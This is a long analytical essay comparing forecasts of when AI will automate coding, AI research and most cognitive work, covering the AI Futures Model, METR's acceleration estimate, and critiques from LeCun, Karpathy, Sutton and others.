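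All three methods gave similar dates for AC. This struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method needs somebody to guess the value at AC, and the same people, who had been publishing dates for years, made all three guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

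The three methods also rely on the same model. Each method determines only how much effective compute AC requires, and the model then estimates when a company will have that much. If the model is wrong about how quickly effective compute grows, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. Their agreement would be more convincing if people who disagreed about timelines had each set up one of the methods.

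### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic led the forecasters to approach the question again. Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7x AI-attributable acceleration from it and used several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
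| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of the company's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing factor by which each ECI point raises uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Model runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

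The two dates for research taste depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty about the parameters. The December date for uplift per ECI point assumes that Anthropic's self-reported uplift is accurate, and the July date assumes that there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, so the whole speed-up happened in twelve months. Davidson's model applies only if better software alone can sustain the loop, and people disagree about whether it can.

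The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and automation levels all leave out any further speed-up from automation. The paper gives this as a reason their dates may be too late, but also warns that employees may overestimate their own uplift. Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's estimate from it, so their dates could all be too early for the same reason.

To produce the filtered model, the forecasters kept the existing model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated future in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the date became later, because going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower growth than in most of the futures they had kept.

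Their final forecasts, which also drew on judgement, were that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI had a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The second forecast assumes that TED-AI would follow SAR very quickly. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI has a 50% chance, for example, TED-AI would have to arrive by the end of the year in about five in seven of the futures where SAR does.

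The November post also reports how badly the August model had done. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November. Something with a 4% chance does happen now and then, but it is more likely that the model was wrong or that the 1.7x is too high. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model in August, and thought that a reading this high had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. Her confidence should now be

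$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 44\%$$

The model predicted too little acceleration, so a better one might give even earlier dates. But the error is a reason not to put much weight on the February 2027 date, because filtering keeps the model's structure and selects its most extreme runs. The authors looked for the cause of the error and couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

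The estimate could also be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. If the total were 1.3x, AI alone would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x Greenblatt had expected this year, so someone who shared his view and trusted the low end of METR's range would have little reason to change their mind.

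In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But some researchers at OpenAI said that their agents still lacked taste and produced low-quality work that people had to check closely before scaling it up. Anthropic's internal models may be better, but this part of the filtered forecast looks most doubtful to methodical outsiders.

### Amodei, Clark and Christiano

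Anthropic's leaders have argued publicly for short timelines for years. According to MIT FutureTech's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), by April 2026 Amodei thought AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, slightly later than he had said in January 2025. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wishes it had defined them more precisely and had also predicted intermediate steps on the way to powerful AI. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether the forecast is on course until the date arrives.

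Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is publicly associated with the idea that AI builds better AI, which then improves AI faster. Apolo, a vendor's blog, adds that Anthropic shares the concern. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports "early signs" that its models are speeding up AI development.

Anthropic sells the technology, so it has a commercial interest in its forecasts. The AI Futures Project still gives a little weight to what AI company researchers expect. If nobody at those companies thought AC could arrive by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will, so the fact that some of them do expect it is some evidence that it will.

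Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself on timelines. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on November 16, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

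Christiano didn't give a median. If the chance stayed at one in three in each following year, the median would be mid-2028, although he might expect the chance to rise or fall.

His argument for a fast change relies on an analogy with mathematics. In the second of three lectures in November, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that the surge of AI-driven advances in mathematics during October surpassed the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. But companies are investing much more in automating it. The difference in computing power is a serious weakness in the analogy, because many ideas in AI can only be tested with expensive experiments, whereas a mathematician can check a proof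 without training a large model.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that any probability of a takeover is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or reference class for one. He also expects much of the risk to come later than the next year. His forecast is useful as a second opinion because it doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model, but it isn't independent evidence, since he is responding to many of the same events.

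### Objections

A reader of the August post questioned the step from uplift to AC, asking why a company would be willing to lose its programmers, however much AI speeds them up. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and can't do the remaining 5% at all. Programmers then work 20 times faster, which is Kokotajlo's threshold for AC. But the company couldn't finish anything without them, so it would keep them and the AI would not be an AC.

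The full AI Futures Model assumes that its curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do will eventually pass 100%, because the AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that some important coding task will always remain beyond AI. That is plausible in the long run, but it gives no particular reason to expect AI to master the last few percent of tasks by 2028. The uplift trend can't show how hard those tasks are while humans are still doing them.

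Measurements of uplift have also fluctuated. Second Thoughts pointed out that the AI Futures Project's own earlier grading put uplift at only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. The project's side replied that AI company revenue had by then risen above the prediction. In November, the project calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have improved very quickly in between, but part of the change could come from the two comparisons using different rough estimates.

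The evidence from OpenAI is harder to reconcile with short timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a metric similar to the main one behind METR's figure of about 2x for Anthropic. OpenAI also published richer data, whereas Anthropic withheld the most important evidence because it said the information could help competitors. Mowshowitz argues that people who see no acceleration are looking at public models, and that it only becomes clear once they include unreleased ones. That may explain why outsiders missed it, but not why OpenAI, which can test its own unreleased models, found so little. Either Anthropic is well ahead in using AI for research or one of the two estimates is off, and the case for short timelines depends on the first explanation.

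Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but has since changed his mind about their implications. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence only concerns the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate AI research, but they expect progress to stall afterwards because AI companies can't easily collect data in other fields, so METR's findings at Anthropic shouldn't change their minds. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove much of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean AI caused less of it.

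Christiano argues, in reply to the first point, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it, so it would not need data from every profession first. If he is right, a company could lose control of an AI that still falls short of TED-AI in some fields. But this argument is about danger and doesn't support the forecast for TED-AI, which requires top-expert ability at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli's objection therefore counts much more against the 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI than against the forecast of SAR in 2027.

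Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions and still puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at not far under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a realistic possibility. He points out that observations of past progress are noisy and that, with exponential growth, a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically. In the uplift model, for example, a doubling time of eight months instead of five delays AC by more than a year, and the available surveys can't rule out either doubling time.

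## The case for 2029 to 2033: steady trends with slower steps after coding

Forecasters in the middle cluster mostly accept the trends that the short cluster relies on. They expect AI to take over coding within a few years, but doubt that everything else will follow within months. Some think AI will speed up AI research only modestly until it can do all the coding. Others expect progress from coding to general expertise to take a long time, or think that current systems lack one or two abilities that ordinary research will supply around the end of the decade.

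The reason behind a forecast affects how it should change with new evidence. If a measurement finds a strong feedback loop, someone who expected a weak one should move to earlier dates, but someone whose forecast depends on a discovery has much less reason to, unless faster research also makes the discovery come sooner.

OpenAI's figures give some support to the idea that the steps after coding will take a long time. OpenAI reports that in October its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. But one pretraining researcher was not at all sure that the human advantage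 in choosing ideas would last.

Another argument is that the recent pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 revision, predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks) used a sizeable share of computing power. Without a much bigger budget, a company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold, but one that already uses half can at most double it. The post still gave a median of about three years to AGI, or roughly 2029, based on the current rate. Time horizons were reportedly still growing tenfold a year in November, so the slowdown hasn't clearly appeared, though the prediction extends through 2027.

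### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The most detailed model behind the middle dates is the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the same people who now expect SAR in 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

The model starts with the automation of coding. It projects a company's computing power and research staff, calculates how fast effective compute will grow, and extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length the forecaster thinks corresponds to AC. Before then, AIs take over a growing share of coding tasks. The model combines human and AI work into one quantity of coding labour, and an increase in that quantity lets the company run experiments faster and find better algorithms sooner. Extra coding labour is only a partial substitute for computing power, so ten times as much coding produces much less than ten times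 as much progress.

The next stage is the automation of research taste, which in the model multiplies what a company learns from its experiments. One parameter sets how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and another sets the gap in taste between a median researcher and a top one. In August, Lifland put that gap at a factor of 4 and Halstead at 4.35, according to the AI Futures Project. By Lifland's estimate, a company that replaced median taste with top-level taste would learn about four times as much from the same experiments.

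In the model, progress after SAR keeps accelerating only if better software improves AI's research ability faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before and makes AI 1.8 times as productive at research. Each doubling then takes about 0.83 times as long as the last. If the first takes four months, even an endless series of doublings would fit into 24 months. If AI instead becomes only 1.3 times as productive each time, every doubling takes about 15% longer than the last and the feedback loop fades. A fairly small difference in the ratio of these two factors therefore separates an intelligence explosion from steady progress.

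The AI Futures Project says that five parameters have the most influence on the results. The most disputed is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time $D$ and each later one takes $r$ times as long as its predecessor, then $n$ doublings take

$$T = D \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

when $r$ is below 1, and simply $nD$ when $r$ is exactly 1. (The actual model applies this to effective compute rather than calendar time.) With an invented $D$ of six months:

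| Doublings still needed | Each as hard as the last ($r = 1$) | Each 10% easier ($r = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |

Kokotajlo defends the second column with a toy model in which AIs start a task ahead of humans but gain less from extra time. The time horizon is the point at which humans catch up. As AIs get better at using extra time, humans take longer to catch up, and eventually they never do, which makes the horizon infinite. A physicist commenting on the December post called infinite horizons "unphysical". He preferred a plain exponential with a much lower horizon requirement for AC, and suggested that one month at 80% reliability might be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this view was reasonable and said the model could represent it.

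Lifland's requirement for AC was 125 years, which is 1,500 times one month and takes about 10.6 more doublings to reach. At six months per doubling, this difference adds more than five years on a plain exponential. Another reader, who set the model so that each doubling was as hard as the last, did not get AC until 2042. The model can therefore produce a date in any of the three clusters, and the middle dates come from the modellers' judgements about quantities nobody has measured. This is partly why they preferred uplift as a method by August.

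*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated. Work that would take unassisted humans six years takes three if AI doubles the average pace, but five if AI raises it by only 20%. The new model also forecasts slower growth in computing power and research staff in later years, which delays the later milestones most.

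METR's November estimate bears on the assumption about early speed-ups. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software progress 1.5 times faster by early 2026, as Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The December model was more cautious, but the 1.7x that the forecasters derive from METR's report would put Anthropic ahead of the original scenario. If that estimate is right, the older model was more accurate about early speed-ups, the assumption that did most to make the newer model's dates later.

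An August update to the forecasting model added the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast progress after AC less likely. METR's report doesn't remove that delay, so someone could accept the 1.7x and still think the forecasting model had been too optimistic about what happens after coding.

### Allowing for unknown errors

For *AI 2027*, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than AC. His own median was 2030, because he thought the model probably had mistakes and omissions he couldn't identify. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made this adjustment, since 2030 by then looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment for the new model, which the group had tested more thoroughly.

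Halstead's reduction of the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60% is a similar adjustment. One way to read it is as a mixture. Suppose he gave the model 80% of the weight and an unspecified alternative 20%. The alternative would then have to give AC a 20% chance by that date:

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 60\%$$

Halstead's reduction for January 2035, from nearly 90% to 80%, would imply a chance of about 40% under the same alternative. It is coherent to put a one-in-five chance on automating coding being much harder than the model assumes. Halstead didn't say he reached his figures this way, but he did name possible causes, including the risk that AI's judgement and alignment improve more slowly than its technical skill.

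Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a later median. Suppose a model predicts a milestone in 20 months, but progress is equally likely to be twice as fast or half as fast as the model assumes. The milestone is then either 10 or 40 months away. The average rises to 25 months because the late error is larger than the early one, but the milestone is still equally likely to come before or after the original median of 20 months. To move the median later, a forecaster has to think that the factors missing from the model mostly slow progress down.

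A model leaves out steps that its authors haven't thought of, and each can cause a delay. The August correction for retraining was one such step, and the authors warned that there might be others. But models can also leave out things that speed progress up. Lifland and Halstead both adjusted the period after AC for this, because the model ignores the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. Lifland's overall adjustments therefore made AC later but shortened the time from AC to superintelligence, whereas simple caution would have lengthened both periods.

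The evidence on which way forecasts usually err now counts against Lifland's adjustment. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Earlier, in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which favoured later dates. Both results can be true, because *AI 2027* was a more aggressive forecast than most of those Todd scored. But a forecaster who always corrected for the latest error would have switched to later dates in February and to earlier ones in October.

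No superhuman coder had arrived by August, so Lifland's adjustment for *AI 2027* also looked successful only when compared with his other beliefs at the time. In November he expected SAR, a harder milestone, to arrive during 2027. If it does, the old model's date of December 2028 was about a year too late, and his adjusted date was two or three years too late.

Allowing for model error would not have removed the November surprise either. If a forecaster had assumed a 20% chance that the model was wrong, and a 20% chance of a 1.7x speed-up in that case, the probability of that speed-up would have risen from the under 4% that Lifland and colleagues report to only about 7%.

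Adjusting a forecast for factors the model leaves out is justified when it widens the range of dates, or when the forecaster can explain why those factors should mostly cause delays. Adding a year or two to the median out of habit is harder to defend after November. Halstead's long tail of late dates still seems reasonable, but the same doubts about the model should also have raised the probability of fast progress above the model's estimate.

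### Hassabis and the missing discoveries

Hassabis arrives at a date around 2030 for different reasons. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can often check the answer. In the natural sciences, someone may have to make a compound or run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right. He also thought that AI still could not come up with the question or the hypothesis itself. In other interviews, he has said that AI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and has mentioned learning continually from experience and planning over long periods.

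October's surge of AI results in mathematics fits his claim that AI will advance first in fields where results can be checked. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can form good hypotheses in chemistry, where he expects delays.

Whether "one or two breakthroughs" implies 2030 depends on how long each one takes. Suppose researchers need two, one after the other, and each takes two years on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times. The median time for both is about 3.4 years, which from January 2026 gives mid-2029. If each takes ten years on average, the median date moves to the early 2040s. Someone can therefore agree with Hassabis about what is missing and still belong in the long cluster. There have been too few comparable breakthroughs to estimate the waiting time well.

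Kokotajlo has made a similar guess about one of these abilities, continual learning. In the discussion of the December model, he said that it would probably come shortly before AGI and might be mostly solved by January 2029 or 2030, though he was very uncertain. Some Anthropic employees had claimed that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, which he thought possible but unlikely. If faster AI research brings such discoveries forward, Hassabis's path to AGI becomes the same as the one in the short-timeline forecasts.

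### The Metaculus questions

The Metaculus median of 2033 is for a question about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the "first general AI system". A single system has to meet four requirements:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human and can send text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or an equivalent, from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
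- score at least 75% on every subject of a standard question-and-answer test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS on the first attempt

It also has to be one integrated system that can, for instance, describe its progress while building the car. A group of specialised programs behind one interface would not count.

Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI that doesn't involve robots. To qualify, a system must pass a less demanding Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns require common sense to interpret, do well on the SAT mathematics section, and be able to explore the whole first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

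Neither question closely matches the milestones in this debate. The harder question's academic and programming requirements were demanding when it was written but are now much easier to meet, so the main remaining obstacles are the Turing test and the model car. An AI could automate all of AI research and still fail both. Companies have little commercial reason to train a model to pass for a human during two hours of hostile questioning, and someone also has to organise the test and announce the result. The 2033 median may therefore reflect expectations about robotics and test-taking more than expectations of slow progress after coding. Although it falls in the middle cluster, it isn't strong evidence for the cluster's mechanism.

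### Who still holds middle dates

Before November, the clearest individual example was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by that point. Instead, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He considered the 2025 pace only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

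By spring 2026 Greenblatt had shortened his timelines, with a median of about early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and a 25% chance by mid-2028. He had come to expect more acceleration from AI and an earlier start to faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. After looking more closely, he moved his forecast slightly later again. This put him near Lifland, though he expected AC a little sooner and TED-AI a little later than Lifland did. Lifland's medians for the two were three years apart, so Greenblatt expected an even longer gap.

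That forecast predates METR's report and shouldn't count as his current view. METR's central estimate is well above the speed-up he had expected this year, so he would have a strong reason to revise his forecast if he accepts that estimate. The dates from Hassabis and Metaculus also predate the report. No prominent forecaster appears to have published a new median between 2029 and 2033 since then.

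Middle dates are probably still common among people who haven't published a number. Mother Jones reports a consensus, even within the AI safety community, that extreme risks such as an AI takeover are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. But this report doesn't use takeover as a milestone, and "a few years" could mean 2028 as easily as 2031. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi comes close to the middle cluster, but his SAR forecast still falls in the short one.

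There are two ways to defend a middle date after November. The first is to doubt METR's estimate. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who expected a small speed-up could reasonably move only part of the way toward that estimate. The second is to accept that SAR may arrive in late 2027 but expect TED-AI two or three years later, in 2029 or 2030, because of the shortage of data from other fields that Tadepalli describes. Few of the arguments for SAR in 2027 count against this view.

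## The case for 2040 or later from missing abilities and new architectures

Some researchers doubt that the trends behind the earlier dates lead to human-level AI. They think current systems lack abilities that more training won't supply, so someone must first invent a new architecture, with neural networks arranged differently and trained on a different task. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this view. Then Meta's chief AI scientist, he left the company in November 2025 after twelve years there and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative.

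The critics mostly point to four gaps: they say current systems have no world model (an internal model that predicts how an environment will change) good enough to plan with, don't learn on the job after training, need far more examples than people do, and generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks. Someone can accept all four and still expect AI to automate AI research soon, because the gaps matter more for some milestones than for others.

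### What a language model learns to predict

Developers train a large language model (LLM) by giving it text and having it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

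The sum is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Companies then train the model further, partly with reinforcement learning, and release it with fixed weights.

This procedure doesn't require the model to predict the state of the world after an action. The model may learn to do so anyway, because knowing what happens when a glass falls off a table helps predict the next sentence of a story about it. The critics and the optimists disagree about how much of this the model learns.

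### Planning with a world model

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gave two reasons why scaling up these models would not be enough. The first is that a model can represent uncertainty about text by giving a probability to every word in a dictionary, but it can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because there are far too many. The second is that the models could not properly search for the best way to reach a goal. This second criticism was fair in 2022, but it is less convincing now that companies have trained models to reason at length.

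His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It has two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers called a representation. One encodes what the system has seen, $x$, and the other encodes what comes next, $y$. A predictor then tries to get from the first representation to the second, and the training error is

$$E = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

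where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the representations, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $z$ stands for whatever the system couldn't have known in advance. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The representations can keep the car's position and speed and drop the trees along the road, while $z$ records whether the car turns left or right. A model that generates video would have to fill in the leaves as well.

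This kind of training can easily fail through what researchers call collapse, in which both encoders produce the same constant output for every input. The prediction is then always perfect, but the system has learned nothing. LeCun's remedy is to reward representations that carry as much information as possible about their inputs, while limiting how much information $z$ can carry.

To plan, the system also needs to take actions into account. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a recent version in which the predictor $P$ receives the current representation and a proposed action $a$, and then receives its own output together with the next action:

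$$\hat{e}_{k+i} = P(\hat{e}_{k+i-1},\ a_{k+i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, H$$

After $H$ imagined steps, the planner measures the distance between the imagined result and the representation of the goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains that planners of this type repeatedly adjust the proposed actions to reduce that distance. The system usually carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

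The best-known demonstration is Meta's V-JEPA 2, published in June 2025. After training on video and a modest amount of robot data, it could plan a robot arm's movements for tasks it had not practised, according to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026). The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a comparable method that generates images. At that rate, a task with 100 actions would still need nearly half an hour of planning. *Value-guided action planning* describes earlier results from JEPA planners as promising but limited. In July 2026, LeCun said that AMI's video models could already tell when something impossible happens on screen, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. This is a company's claim about its own models, and detecting an impossible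 event is easier than planning actions.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the more ambitious part of LeCun's design, a stack of JEPAs in which the lower levels predict muscle movements over a fraction of a second and the higher levels predict things like "catch the train". In 2022 he called planning across these levels a largely unsolved problem. He admitted that the module meant to divide a task into subgoals was the most mysterious part of the proposal.

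LeCun went further at a summit in India in February 2026, where he said that agents can't exist without predicting the consequences of their actions and that LLMs can't do this, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. This is hard to reconcile with coding agents that reportedly finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. Either LLMs predict consequences well enough in software, or software work doesn't require it. In the same speech, LeCun acknowledged that LLMs are strong in areas where language supports reasoning, such as code, mathematics and law.

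LeCun's argument is a good reason to expect HLMI to take a long time, because HLMI includes physical work. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that SAR could arrive this decade, since AI research is largely code and mathematics.

### Do errors accumulate?

In lectures since 2023, LeCun has also argued that an LLM can't stay on course for long, because it produces its answer one token at a time and each token builds on the last. Suppose every step has an independent chance $e$ of an error that ruins the answer. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is then

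$$(1-e)^n$$

A system that makes an error on one step in a thousand completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and a 10,000-step task about 0.005% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions behind it are doubtful. Errors aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem will make many mistakes on it and few on the next one. Errors are also often reversible. A coding agent can run its program, see that it crashes and fix the bug. The table uses the same average error rate throughout and changes only these assumptions:

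| Assumption (invented) | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, none corrected | 37% | 0.005% |
| Independent errors, 90% corrected | 90% | 37% |
| Independent errors, 99% corrected | 99% | 90% |
| No correction, but all errors fall in one task in ten | 90% | 90% |

The error rate also changes from one model to the next. If the formula held exactly, a tenfold longer time horizon would require a tenfold lower rate of uncorrected errors. Time horizons have reportedly been growing about tenfold a year, so the formula implies a limit only if something stops the error rate from falling.

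JEPA planners have the same problem. They feed their own predictions back in at each imagined step, so a small error in the first step can become larger by the twentieth. The usual fix is to act, look at the result and plan again, much as a coding agent does when it runs its tests.

The argument from error accumulation is more convincing for work where a wrong step is hard to detect. A flawed assumption in a business plan, for example, may go unnoticed for two years. This fits Redwood Research's estimates, in which AI time horizons are far longer on software tasks that are easy to check. Error accumulation therefore helps to explain why AI is better at some tasks than others, but we can't conclude from it that this unevenness will last until 2040.

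### Learning on the job

An LLM's weights don't change while people use it. It can use the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once, but it keeps nothing after the conversation ends unless other software saves notes. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this lack of lasting memory among the main limitations of LLMs, and AMI says its systems will have persistent memory.

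Dwarkesh Patel made the economic version of the argument in a 2025 essay. He argued that employees are often not much use in their first month but become valuable by learning what their colleagues want, noticing their own mistakes and picking up small improvements. He compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, but even good notes wouldn't be enough for any of them to learn to play.

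Companies can partly solve this by lengthening the context window, letting an agent keep files of notes, or regularly retraining the model on records of its own work. Retraining is the closest to how people learn, but it can damage abilities the model already had, and keeping a separate set of weights for every customer is expensive. However, a company can copy an improved model to every user at once, whereas a person has to teach each colleague what they learned. AI that learned only half as well as a person on the job might therefore still improve faster overall.

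This gap matters most for TED-AI, because most white-collar jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. It matters less for AI research, where the company training the model also employs the researchers and can collect as much data about their work as it likes. The gap also doesn't clearly support a date of 2040 or later, since Patel and Kokotajlo both thought researchers would probably close it well before then.

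Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a more radical objection. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, his 2025 essay with David Silver, argues that AI trained on human data can't go far beyond what humans already know, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and results. In an interview with Patel later that year, Sutton said that an LLM has no real goal, and that it learns what a person would say next but gets no feedback from the world on whether that was right. He thinks a system that learned continually from experience wouldn't need a separate training phase.

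Current training already includes some learning from the results of a model's own actions, such as when a model attempts a programming problem thousands of times and developers reward the attempts that pass the tests. Sutton's objection applies better to the period after training, when the model is in use and no longer learns.

The critics agree that something is missing, but they agree much less about what it is. Sutton and LeCun also disagree about the remedy. LeCun's 2022 paper has a section called "Reward is not enough", a reply to an earlier paper that Sutton co-wrote. LeCun argues there that a reward is a single number and teaches very little per attempt, so a system should learn most of what it knows by observing. The robotics chapter of a 2025 panel report from AAAI, the main international society for AI research, takes nearly the opposite position, that a system can't learn how to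 act just by watching video.

Andrej Karpathy's list of missing abilities is more practical. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that agents couldn't remember what people told them, weren't good enough at using computers, and handled images and other kinds of input too poorly to work like an employee. He thought all of this was fixable and would take about a decade. He said he based this estimate on about fifteen years of watching people in the field make predictions, not on a model.

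Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars at Tesla explains some of his caution. He said that each additional "nine" of reliability, meaning a tenfold fall in the error rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the previous one, and that his team gained two or three in five years. If time horizons really are growing tenfold a year because errors are becoming rarer, AI agents are gaining about a nine a year on tasks like METR's, roughly twice the rate he remembers. Self-driving cars may still be the better comparison for work where mistakes are dangerous, since developers can't let cars crash repeatedly to learn what went wrong.

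### Sample efficiency and unfamiliar tasks

LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous amounts of data and practice. He says this is because the teenager already has a good world model and only has to learn how a car fits into it.

He has a second argument about data. In an interview covered by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he estimated that a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes in round numbers, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

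$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

A small child has taken in as much raw data as the largest models. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The two arguments don't fit together very well. If the child has already received 115 terabytes, then children aren't obviously more efficient learners than LLMs per byte. They learn from different material. If one counts only words, the child is far more efficient, since a four-year-old has probably heard tens of millions of them and the LLM has read several hundred thousand times as many. Bytes are also a poor measure of information, because one second of video usually looks much like the next. And people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, which suggests that most of the visual data isn't necessary.

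"Text alone" is also becoming a less accurate description of training, because many companies now include images, sound and video. LeCun replies that generating such data token by token is the wrong way to learn from it. That may be true, but it is a claim about efficiency, and an inefficient method can sometimes still work for a company with enough computing power.

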